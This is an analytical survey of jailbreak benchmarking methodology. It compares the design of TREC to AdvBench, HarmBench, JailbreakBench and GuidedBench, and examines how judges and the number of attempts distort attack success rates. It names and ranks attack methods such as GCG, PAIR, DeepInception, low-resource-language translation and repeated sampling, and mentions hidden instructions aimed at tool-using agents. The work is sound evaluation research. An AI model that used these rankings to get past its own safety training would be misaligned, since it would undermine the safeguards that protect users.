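# Lessons from organized evaluation campaigns for consolidating jailbreak benchmarks

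## What jailbreak benchmarks and evaluation campaigns are

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model produce harmful output that it would normally refuse to produce. Developers train chat models to refuse requests such as those for help with a violent crime, and a jailbreak gets around that training by putting the same request in another form. A jailbreak benchmark is a fixed procedure for measuring how often jailbreaks succeed. It consists of a set of harmful requests, one or more attacks, and a rule for deciding from the model's answer whether an attack succeeded.

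An evaluation campaign is a recurring, centrally organized test in which many teams run their systems on the same task and an organizer scores them. Most are modeled on TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has held for search systems since 1992. Before TREC, search researchers used many small, separate tests whose results nobody could combine. Jailbreak research is in a similar position now, so it can learn from how search research solved this problem.

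### One jailbreak test from start to finish

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a tester wants to know how well that training holds up.

The tester writes a hundred plain questions, called seed prompts, each asking who the murderer is in a particular novel. The tester sends each one unaltered to the model being tested, called the target model, and keeps the answer. The tester then applies an attack, which here is any fixed procedure for rewording a question. This turns each seed prompt into an attack prompt that still asks for the murderer's name, and the tester sends those too. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether each response reveals the ending. Suppose the judge finds that 5 responses to the plain questions and 40 responses to the reworded ones reveal it. The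 attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which the judge counts the attack as successful, is then 40%, against a baseline of 5%.

Most of the difficulty is in judging the responses. Suppose the target model answers a reworded question with several paragraphs about the novel but names the wrong character. It has neither refused nor revealed the answer. A judge that looks only for phrases of refusal will record a success, while a judge that checks the name will not. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the automated judges in common use define success differently, so one may accept a response that another rejects.

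Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark built on 100 kinds of misuse, put the attacker's task in one line. Find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where G is the harmful goal and LLM(P) is the target model's response to P. The judge compares the response with the original goal G and not with the reworded prompt, so a response can follow the attack prompt to the letter and still fail to count. The line also makes plain that a success rate never belongs to an attack alone, or to a model alone. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, trace it to the judge, the settings of the attack (among them the number of attempts) and the settings under which the target model generates text.

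MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks for AI systems, published a full-sized example in October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The team chose 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven categories of harm. They screened candidate seeds by how several models behaved on them, then had people check whether each seed was suitable for rewording. They gave every seed to eight models with downloadable weights, both unchanged and with a jailbreak attack applied. Each exchange was one prompt and one response, with no memory of earlier exchanges. A group of judge models, calibrated against human labels, marked whether each response violated a written safety standard.

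Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain seeds to 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues call this difference of about 7.6 percentage points the Resilience Gap. Without the plain condition, they would have attributed the full 18.65% to the attacks, although the rate was already more than half that with no attack.

Oddly, the pairing also showed that three of the five larger models gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than without it. That may be real robustness, but the models may equally have failed to understand the reworded prompts or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The judges may also have erred. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on such a test but be useless. Chao and colleagues guard against this by testing whether a model or defence also refuses 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful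 ones.

### Cranfield and the test collection

The search half of this history starts in the 1960s, when the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, wanted to find the best way to index technical literature. They assembled 1,400 documents and 225 requests, and recorded which documents answered which requests. Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* describes the documents as abstracts of aerospace engineering articles and gives the number of requests as 200. The rival indexing methods included assigning terms from a fixed vocabulary and simply using the words in the abstract.

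*TREC*, a short history by the manager of NIST's retrieval group (Voorhees, 2007), describes Cleverdon's findings as highly controversial in their day, but his method remained in use. Researchers now call what he built a test collection. It has three parts: a set of documents, a set of topics (statements of what a searcher wants to know), and relevance judgments, which identify the documents the system should return for each topic. For each topic, the system should rank the relevant documents above the rest. Its scores are based on precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that are retrieved.

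A test collection is also reusable. Once the judgments exist, researchers can use them to score systems that played no part in building the collection, and can try ten variants of an idea in an afternoon without asking anyone to judge more documents.

The method rests on major simplifications, which Soboroff (2024) lists in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. The documents and the searchers' needs stay fixed. Relevance means being on topic, and the relevance of one document does not depend on any other. The searcher asks once and gets one list. Real searching is not much like this, as critics said from the start. Voorhees (2019), in *The Evolution of Cranfield*, argues that the method succeeded largely because of its limits. The ranking task is close enough to what users do to be informative, and abstract enough to be cheap and widely applicable. This argument is persuasive, but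 it depends on the simplifications being harmless for the purpose at hand.

### Retrieval research around 1990

Other groups built collections over the next two decades. Each had "its own quirks, and its own bugs," in Soboroff's words, and none went much beyond 10,000 documents. Documents were expensive to obtain and label, computers were small, and each group worked out for itself how to build a collection. But Zobel, Webber and colleagues (2011) point out in *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure* that the makers of these collections curated them thoroughly and generally judged every document for every topic, which was impractical for later, larger collections.

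How people used the collections was as much a problem as the collections themselves. Voorhees writes that some groups shared data, but they made no concerted effort to work on the same data, use the same measures, and compare results across systems. Operators of commercial search services doubted that techniques developed on such small collections would work on their own much larger ones. Some experimenters wondered whether test collections were still useful.

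The Cambridge researcher Karen Spärck Jones had already made this complaint in 1981. Harman's *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* quotes her as writing that the most striking feature of twenty years of testing was its "lack of consolidation." Successive tests supported a few broad generalizations, but researchers had not built one test on another in detail, so they could not explain the generalizations or know whether better systems were possible. The small size of the test collections was a separate problem. Harman mentions techniques, such as searching by phrases, that seemed as if they should work but repeatedly showed no gain on these collections. Nobody could tell whether the ideas were bad or the tests were too small to show a benefit.

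### How TREC began, and how a round works

In 1991 the US defence research agency DARPA asked NIST to build a test collection of around a million documents for evaluating the search technology that came out of DARPA's Tipster project. NIST proposed also organizing a workshop, open to anyone, where participants could discuss the wider problems of test collections, and DARPA agreed.

Under this offer, NIST covered a cost that no single research team could afford. It used the participants' search results to choose which documents to label. Participants also found faults in the collection as they used it, in time for the next one.

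The first TREC conference, in November 1992, had 25 systems by Harman's count at the time, though Harman's later summary in *The Text Retrieval Conferences* gives 28 participants. The data consisted of 742,611 documents from newspapers, newswires, magazines and government publications. Harman notes in *Overview of the Second Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-2)* that this was the first time such groups had compared results on the same data with the same evaluation methods.

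Two details of that first round matter for jailbreak testing. First, NIST wrote down what counted as relevant before any system ran. For a topic on rail strikes, a document about an ongoing strike had to give the strike's location, how long it had lasted and the state of negotiations, not just mention it in passing. Second, NIST sorted results by how much human help had gone into them. Teams had to report whether they built their queries automatically, wrote them by hand, or revised them after looking at some results, because comparisons that ignore effort have little value.

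Most teams had spent their time getting their software to handle so much text, and Harman advised against judging any method better or worse from one round of scores. She thought the purpose of comparing methods was to cover more techniques than any one group could try, not to find a winner.

The yearly cycle has stayed roughly the same since. TREC is divided into tracks, each of which covers one kind of search problem and is run by volunteer coordinators.

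1. The organizers of a track release a set of documents and a set of topics.
2. Each team runs its system and returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. TREC calls one system's complete output a run.
3. Assessors at NIST read the documents that the teams' systems ranked highest, a shortcut called pooling, and decide which are relevant.
4. NIST scores the runs and sends the results back.
5. Everyone meets at NIST to discuss the findings, argue about method and plan the next round.

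Soboroff reports that assessing a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks. He gives the experience this work requires as the reason for running campaigns rather than leaving everyone to build a collection alone. Teams submit their runs before the judgments exist, so nobody can tune a system to the answers. NIST then publishes the collection and the scoring program for anyone to use. The program computes about 85 different numbers for a run, but Zobel and colleagues credit the TREC years with reducing many incomparable measures to a few that everyone reports. This reduction is at least the start of consolidation in Spärck Jones's sense. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, cover the 2025 edition, and NIST's *Call for Participation* set the 2026 round for February to November.

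Evidence on whether search improved as a result of TREC is mixed. The developers of SMART, a retrieval system from Cornell University, kept a frozen copy of the version they entered in each of the first eight TRECs and ran every copy on every year's collection. The latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest, and Voorhees takes SMART as representative of the field, since its results consistently tracked those of other systems. Zobel and colleagues, after adjusting scores so that they could compare different years, found little or no evidence of improvement between 1994 and 2008. The two findings are in tension, though both can be true if most of the gain came in the first few rounds. A campaign makes progress measurable but does not guarantee it. Zobel and colleagues could run their check only because TREC had archived the old runs.

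### Shared tasks in language processing

In research on language processing, an organized evaluation campaign is called a shared task. Members of a research community organize the challenge, and teams submit systems to solve one specific problem. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) describes shared tasks as numerous and varied.

The Message Understanding Conferences were an early evaluation campaign, and Harman names them as the inspiration for TREC. A US Navy research centre began them in 1987 to encourage work on the automatic analysis of military messages. The first had no formal evaluation, and each group chose its own format for recording what a message contained. By the second, in 1989, the task was to fill in a form with ten slots for details such as the type of event, the time and the place. Grishman and Sundheim describe the procedure in *Message Understanding Conference*.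 Teams received sample messages and instructions and built a system. Shortly before the conference they received new messages, ran the system on them without changing it, and had the output scored against an answer key prepared by hand. Only groups that submitted to the evaluation could attend.

WMT, the yearly campaign for machine translation, has run since 2006. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organizers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Each year the organizers gather recent texts and commission new translations, so that the test material is unlikely to have appeared in the systems' training data. They also pay for human evaluation. In 2025, one system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language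 pair, but human evaluators ranked it considerably below the best. For its next round, WMT (2026) announced that it would not release preliminary results based on automatic scores. The teams had two weeks, from 18 June to 2 July, to translate the test texts and submit their translations.

### The same move for jailbreaks?

The parts of a jailbreak test could fill the roles that a campaign needs, with seed prompts as the topics, the target models' responses as the runs, and the judge in place of NIST's assessors. Published success rates are hard to compare, which Maple and colleagues attribute to differences in harm categories, prompts, attacks, models, judges and scoring rules. Voorhees gives a similar account of retrieval in 1990. JailbreakBench supplies shared data and a public leaderboard, but Chao and colleagues describe it as an open-ended project and expressly not a competition. It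 has no rounds and no yearly meeting at which participants decide what to change.

The analogy is weakest on the first of Cranfield's simplifications, that the material stays fixed. An abstract on wing design does not change when someone builds a better search engine, but an attacker who learns of a new defence can change the attack, and a developer who obtains the test prompts can train a model to refuse exactly those. Chao and colleagues hold that a proper test of a defence needs attacks tailored to it, since replaying attacks devised against an undefended model gives only a lower bound on how badly the defence can fail. Maple and colleagues test only known attacks and keep the particular ones they used secret, partly so that developers cannot prepare for them. Retrieval researchers consolidated their testing by agreeing on data, judgments and measures and keeping them fixed long enough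 to compare results. It is unclear whether jailbreak testing can do the same, since attackers and developers both have strong reasons to adapt as soon as they see the test.

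## Why jailbreak benchmarks multiply

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018. Only 7 reach the catalogue's "Popular" tier, which requires a benchmark to be a clear community standard or have strong evidence of citation. By the time the catalogue came out in April 2026, the GitHub repositories for 137 of the benchmarks had gone stale, as had 96 of the Hugging Face datasets. Solanke concludes that the field is fragmented, with many benchmarks but little agreement on what their scores mean.

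*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and was not meant to be exhaustive. The reviewers read benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new kinds of method, at about 160, and then continued to 210 to make sure. The total number of benchmarks could be much higher.

Both totals include safety benchmarks of every kind, such as tests for social bias, toxic language and leaks of private data. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 13 are jailbreak datasets, built to draw unsafe answers from models trained to respond safely, and all 13 appeared since August 2023. That is roughly three new ones every four months. The figure is a minimum, because the review leaves out datasets with images and any that were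 not freely downloadable.

Counting datasets understates the problem because researchers also use them in different ways. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) compared ten papers on automated attacks and found at least nine distinct ways of running the evaluation. The papers also rarely tested the same attacks against each other, so readers could not tell from them which attack was strongest.

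### The best-known benchmarks side by side

AdvBench is the oldest of the well-known sets. Zou and colleagues released it in July 2023 in a paper mainly about a new attack. It contains 520 harmful requests, which *Behind the Mask* (2025) describes as generally direct about their harmful intent. Its origin is already a little confused, since *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits it to a 2022 paper by another group.

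Huang and colleagues also sorted the contents of several benchmarks into one list of 20 harmful topics. This gives a common basis for comparing benchmarks that each use their own categories.

| Benchmark | Year | Requests | Topics covered, of 20 | Judge | What is public | Fault in earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | 6 | Search for phrases of refusal | Requests | None in particular; it came with a new attack |
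| HarmBench | 2024 | 510, of which 110 include an image | 14 | Language model trained for the job; text matching for copyright | Requests, code and judge | Incompatible test procedures, narrow sets of requests, judges that are easy to fool |
| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | 10 | Automatic score for refusal, specificity and convincingness | Requests and judge | Counting useless answers as successful attacks |
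| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100, plus 100 harmless ones | 13 | General language model with a custom prompt | Requests, code, judge, attack prompts and responses | Results nobody could reproduce; duplicate or impossible requests |

SORRY-Bench, another well-known set, has its own harm categories. Maple and colleagues single it out because its developers control access to the data and number its versions, whereas the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks release their prompts and judges openly.

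The four benchmarks in the table share only five of the 20 topics: financial crime, cyberattacks, harm to the public interest, discrimination and disinformation. HarmBench lacks the requests for medical, legal and financial advice found in JailbreakBench, but it covers drugs, terrorism and dangerous items, which JailbreakBench does not. The benchmarks also group the topics they share differently. HarmBench has seven categories, while JailbreakBench has ten, taken from OpenAI's usage policies. Maple and colleagues point out that a result for one type of harm therefore does not carry over from one benchmark to another.

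The table also includes two benchmarks intended as standards. In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues called for a standardized benchmark and introduced HarmBench, with results for 18 attacks on 33 models. In April, Chao and colleagues wrote that the field had no clear standard of practice, and they introduced JailbreakBench.

JailbreakBench took 27% of its harmful requests from HarmBench and an earlier competition run by some of the same people, and another 18% from AdvBench. The remaining 55% were written for the benchmark. HarmBench comes with a common set of attacks, whereas JailbreakBench fixes how researchers test a defence but leaves the attack open, so that attacks can be tailored to each defence. JailbreakBench also compared HarmBench's judge with five others on 300 responses and chose a different one. Each of these decisions is hard to fault on its own, but the result was two standards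 within about two months.

### How far the two standards spread

Huang and colleagues surveyed 37 attack methods published since 2022 and listed the data each study used. At least 23 of the studies used AdvBench. Two used HarmBench, two used JailbreakBench and one used StrongREJECT. The gap is partly due to timing, because many of the studies came out before HarmBench existed. But Huang and colleagues also suspect a lock-in effect. Earlier papers mostly used AdvBench with a search for refusal phrases, so researchers proposing new attacks must do the same to compare their results with earlier ones.

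Even the 23 studies that used AdvBench did not all run the same test. Nine of them used a subset, usually of 50 requests. Across the survey, about ten studies wrote some or all of their own requests.

Later papers show growing use of HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Two months after the preliminary release of JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues named several groups using it, including the Google team behind the Gemini 1.5 model. Some had taken the requests, some the stored attack prompts, and one the instructions for the judge. By September 2026, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences, could describe AdvBench, HarmBench and the JailbreakBench requests as widely used. The study chose its judge separately from the data, after a small comparison of four judges against human labels.

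Papers also use different selections of HarmBench requests. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) tests a defence on 320 of them, along with 400 prompts selected from another benchmark and several other sets. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses 300 HarmBench requests and all 520 from AdvBench, and applies six attacks chosen for the study. Both papers report results "on HarmBench", but readers can't safely compare them.

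Researchers adopted both benchmarks, but largely as a source of requests. Mazeika and colleagues had wanted to standardize the whole procedure, including the length of the answers, because they found that length alone could change a success rate by up to 30% under the older scoring methods. The procedure is the part that other researchers have most often dropped.

Companies that release models were slower still, at least at first. Röttger and colleagues examined the announcements of 29 leading models in July 2024. Sixteen reported some measurement of safety, and 11 of those relied at least partly on private data. Fourteen open datasets appeared in the announcements, 6 of them only once. None of the benchmarks in the table was among the five most used. Three of the four were only months old at that point, though, so this is better evidence of the habits they had to displace than of how they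 have fared since.

### Four explanations

People want different things from a safety test, which explains much of why there are so many. Röttger and colleagues classify 53 of their 144 datasets as tests of safety in general, 33 as tests of social bias, 25 as tests of one narrow aspect of safety and 23 as tests of moral or social values, with 10 left over. A test of gender bias, for example, is not a substitute for a jailbreak benchmark.

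Jailbreak benchmarks also serve different purposes. Maple and colleagues mention a leaderboard from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, that covers only weapons capable of mass harm and offensive hacking. That may be enough for someone worried about catastrophes, but a company putting a chatbot on its website also has to think about hate speech and self-harm. HarmBench and StrongREJECT differ on what counts as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if the code it wrote does not work, because they want to measure a model's safeguards separately from its general ability. The StrongREJECT team holds that an answer with little useful content should score low. A developer checking whether refusal training holds up might prefer the HarmBench rule, while an analyst estimating real danger would probably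 prefer the StrongREJECT one.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench serve much the same users and share some of their requests, so differences in purpose don't explain why both exist. Nor do such differences explain why every group draws up its own categories of harm. TREC's tracks also serve different purposes, but they belong to one campaign. The purpose of a safety benchmark is often hard to tell from the outside. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they examined say explicitly which risks they leave uncovered.

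**Repairing faults.** Most papers that introduce a new benchmark list faults in older ones, and the complaints are usually justified. Huang and colleagues reviewed about 18,000 answers to requests from six existing datasets. They found requests that models answer without any attack, requests already wrapped in an artificial scenario, requests too vague to have a checkable answer, and requests that sound criminal only because of a word such as "illegally". In a small check by Mazeika and colleagues, one of them searched Google for answers to 20 requests sampled from AdvBench and found them for half. A model that answers those requests adds little to what a search engine offers.

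These faults can change scores substantially. Some attacks with reported success rates above 90% on earlier benchmarks did far worse on GuidedBench, where the best attack reached only about 30%. Part of that drop, however, comes from a different definition of success. For GuidedBench, Huang and colleagues wrote a checklist for each request and scored each answer by the share of items it contained. An attack that always produced a third of the dangerous content would score about 33%, whereas a yes-or-no judge might give it 100%.

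This explanation does not account for why a repair should produce a new benchmark rather than a new edition of the old one. At TREC, NIST could act on such faults in the next round. The repair of AdvBench has gone differently. Huang and colleagues pooled 1,823 requests from the six datasets, selected 200, rewrote most of them and published the result as a seventh dataset. The other six remained available, and authors were still using AdvBench in 2026. New editions are possible, as SORRY-Bench's numbered versions show, but someone has to be responsible for them.

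Researchers who find fault with a benchmark also tend to be the ones offering a replacement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compares judges on two sets of labelled responses, each from a team that had also proposed one of the judges under comparison. The paper lists this as a limitation, since a judge and its test data may share assumptions. This need not involve bad faith, but a new benchmark brings its makers a paper and citations in a way that correcting someone else's does not.

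Some new benchmarks are needed because existing ones don't cover new kinds of systems. An AI agent that reads web pages and uses tools can encounter hostile instructions hidden in what it reads, and a list of harmful requests doesn't test for that. AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks for such agents, therefore include working environments for the agent to act in. WASP also records separately whether the attacker diverted the agent from its task and whether the attacker then achieved their goal, a distinction that a single question and answer can't capture. Other benchmarks cover particular languages, such as JailBench for Chinese, or models that accept images.

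New settings probably do not explain most of the growth, though, because most benchmarks do not use them. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks rely on isolated exchanges of one question and one answer. In Solanke's catalogue, 165 of 195 are in English only. These figures cover all safety benchmarks. Jailbreak benchmarks might be somewhat more varied, but they would have to be very different for new settings to explain most of their growth. A new setting also does not always require a new benchmark. HarmBench, for example, includes 110 requests with images as well as 400 in text.

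One team can write a set of prompts quickly and without consulting anyone. Röttger and colleagues found that 42 of the 144 datasets they reviewed had a thousand entries or fewer, the smallest having 40, and that the creators of these small sets tended to write the entries themselves. Language models have made this even easier. Of the 102 datasets released in 2023 and 2024, 21 consisted entirely of machine-written prompts, and for one of these GPT-3.5 produced 200 harmful questions.

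Agreeing on a shared benchmark takes more work than creating a new one. Someone has to find the other teams, settle on harm categories and a judge with them, and then maintain the benchmark. MLCommons tried to get many organizations behind one jailbreak benchmark, and it needed two preparatory versions before it had a complete run.

This explanation fits the numbers better than the others. If requests are easy to write but datasets are hard to maintain, there should be many small datasets, many one-time contributors, and a lot of abandoned code. Röttger and colleagues count 156 institutions that contributed to the datasets they cover, 101 of them to just one. Solanke's 137 stale repositories also fit this explanation.

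The explanation that jailbreak benchmarks are easy to make fits poorly with the ones people actually use. HarmBench covered 18 attacks and 33 models, and one of those attacks took 20 minutes to produce a single prompt even against a small model. Chao and colleagues had three experts label responses before they chose a judge. Ease also explains only why a team *can* make another benchmark, while the faults in existing ones give it a good reason to do so. The evidence points to a combination of causes: real faults keep turning up, one team can write a replacement more easily than it can negotiate a repair, and in most cases there is no organizer to whom anyone could send the repair.

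### Has the growth already stopped?

The number of new benchmarks in the catalogue rose by 307% in 2023, to a peak of 57, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke takes a more hopeful view, reading the decline as a sign that the field is starting to move from producing benchmarks to curating and refining them.

The difficulty is that Röttger and colleagues find no such fall in 2024. Solanke's percentages imply the approximate figures below for 2022 and 2024.

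| New benchmarks or datasets | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solanke | about 14 | 57 | about 47 |
| Röttger and colleagues | 17 | 43 | 59 |

The two lists have different inclusion rules, so their totals need not match, but both should show the decline if it were real and large. Incomplete coverage of recent years could easily produce Solanke's curve. People usually learn of a benchmark because other papers use it, which takes a year or two, so any catalogue will tend to list too few recent benchmarks. Solanke warns that the 2026 figure is provisional because the year was not over, but the 2025 figure is probably provisional too, as is the 2024 figure to some extent.

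The same bias could have affected Röttger and colleagues' count, because they found about a third of their datasets by following references, and a paper can cite only what already exists. Their count was still highest in the latest year, which makes the rise in 2024 more believable than the fall. There is no comparable second count for 2025, so a real decline that year remains possible. Repeating Solanke's search in 2028 would help settle the question. If the totals for 2024 and 2025 grow much more than the total for 2023, the peak was an artefact.

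Researchers' reuse of existing data is better evidence for consolidation. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before, and they see this as a sign of maturity. The same few datasets also recur in papers from 2025 and 2026. But neither trend reduces the number of benchmarks, because a team that recombines old requests still publishes a new dataset. Two teams that start from HarmBench can also end up with different subsets, attacks and judges.

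New jailbreak benchmarks keep appearing. In September 2025, *Behind the Mask* justified its benchmark on the grounds that requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench state the harm openly, while its own hide the harm inside ordinary-looking technical tasks. This is sensible to test, but it repeats the pattern of introducing a new benchmark to address a weakness in earlier ones.

### The case for keeping several

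When jailbreak researchers usually relied on one benchmark, AdvBench, its weaknesses affected most of the attack literature at once. Solanke notes that the paper that introduced AdvBench had collected more than 2,600 citations while still a preprint without peer review. Many of those citations are probably for the paper's attack rather than its data, but researchers were still building on unchecked work.

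Several benchmarks also provide a check on each other. Training a model to refuse the exact requests on five published lists is more work than doing it for one, and a model trained on only one list can be detected by its poor results on the other four. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* uses this kind of check by giving more weight to results that hold across both of its datasets. However, the check is weaker than the number of benchmarks suggests, because some of them share requests. JailbreakBench takes 45% of its harmful requests from earlier sets, so it is not an independent check on AdvBench or HarmBench.

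Settling on a standard too early is also a risk. Yu and colleagues judge that 170 of their 210 benchmarks test only for dangers people already know and understand, and that just 2 test for entirely unforeseen ones. A standard agreed today would mostly contain what is easy to test today. Coverage is another problem, since none of the four benchmarks in the table includes more than 14 of the 20 topics. Mazeika and colleagues expect developers to care about different harms, and a medical company and a games company are unlikely to need exactly the same list.

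These are good arguments for having several sets of requests, but not for having several ways of scoring the answers. Nobody learns anything when one laboratory cuts off answers earlier than another, or when two papers that report HarmBench results use different judges. TREC has a common scoring program, and Röttger and colleagues ask for similar shared software in safety testing, so that anyone can run the same evaluation in the same way.

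The sets could be fairly small, too. Huang and colleagues resampled their own results to see how many requests a comparison of attacks needs. With 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval around a success rate was on average 6.21 percentage points wide, while the gaps between attacks were typically above 10. Going from 100 to 200 requests added little precision. If that holds for other attacks and models, a shared test could have room for several lists from different teams, as long as the teams let someone else decide how to score them.

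## What an attack success rate measures and who judges success

An exact definition of the attack success rate has to include the number of attempts and the judge. Most attack papers use some version of this one. Take n harmful requests, and let the target model give up to K responses to each. A judge J marks every response as a successful attack or a failed one. Then

ASR(J, K) = (number of requests with at least one response that J marks as successful) / n.

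Nguyen and colleagues point out that this attack success rate is a share of requests, not of responses. An attack that fails 99 times on a request and succeeds once counts as successful on that request.

### The number of attempts

Suppose that every attempt on a request has the same probability p of success, and that the attempts are independent. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability

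1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. With 400 attempts it rises to about 98%, even though the attack itself is no better.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so the average chance of success on one attempt is not enough to predict the success rate after more attempts. Suppose Model A always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80, while Model B answers each of the 100 one time in five. Both score 20% on a single attempt. After 49 attempts at each request, Model A still scores 20%, and Model B scores practically 100%.

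Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models from Meta. They took 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 generation settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where a model's output is most random. The rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on one try, but they also left fewer requests with almost no chance of success, so more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

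Chouldechova and colleagues checked a comparison in which earlier researchers had reported attack success rates of 89% for a method that varies the generation settings and 31% for GCG, a well-known attack that adds a computed string to the request. The 89% came from 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the 31% came from one response per request. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The team likens the comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

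By this measure, repeating the plain request is a strong attack. The team sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The study that supplied the requests had tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88% on that model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of those attacks seem to have added little.

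An attack that gets 50 attempts needs a baseline that also gets 50. Maple and colleagues avoid a mismatch in the MLCommons benchmark by allowing one response per prompt both with and without the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate at several values of K, the number of attempts, so that readers can compare attacks at the value they care about.

### Eight attacks under three judges

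In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) using 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results in three ways.

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second judge is a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, following the written instructions of StrongREJECT. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other response scores

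(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8,

and counts as a success above 0.5. A response with two 3s scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while a 3 and a 4 are enough to pass.

The table gives the percentage of successes over all three models, 150 cases for each attack.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (automated rephrasing) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
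| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context demonstrations | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have little training text, ranks first among the attacks under keyword matching and last under the model judge. The team read Vicuna's final responses to this attack and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The top three attacks under keyword matching all rank in the bottom half under the model judge.

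The disagreement is more than a difference in strictness, so no conversion factor would turn one column into another. The classifier counts no successes for DeepInception, while the model judge counts 56 out of 150, but on translated requests the classifier counts far more successes than the model judge.

The number of attempts also affected which attack scored higher. On Vicuna, under the model judge, DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, and rewriting scored 64% with up to 25. When the team allowed each attack at most five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting's 32-point lead became a 50-point lead for DeepInception. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the response limit alone may not explain its fall. DeepInception's rise fits the earlier point that some requests are more likely to succeed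 than others. If every request had a 32% chance on each attempt, five attempts would give about 85% rather than 66%.

In another experiment, the team sent the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. With one response per request, none of the judges had found a success. With a hundred, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge. One researcher read the responses and put the rate at about 42%, by an informal standard. Some responses that keyword matching counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. Still, a model that refuses a request once may well comply when asked again, and a test with one response per request would miss this.

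The study tested small models, two of them from 2023, and the attacks in the table had unequal budgets, from one response to 25. The team did not repeat the whole experiment to measure random variation, and it claims no statistical significance. It also did not check the model judge against independent human labels. That judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search. This may have favored persuasion, which came first under this judge, though PAIR had the same help and came sixth. The table is therefore weak evidence about which attack is strongest, but much better evidence that the answer depends on the judge, because the gaps between judges are so large and reading the responses explains the biggest one.

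### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. To say what a rate estimates, a researcher has to specify which responses count as harmful, what population the requests represent, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. The comparison between 392 responses and one fails this first condition, even with a perfect judge.

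Second, each rate must be an accurate measurement of the quantity it is supposed to estimate. The judge is only a substitute for the true standard of harm, and it makes two kinds of error: it misses harmful responses and it counts harmless ones. If α is the true success rate, then for one response per request the expected reported rate is

(share of harmful responses caught) × α + (share of harmless responses wrongly counted) × (1 − α).

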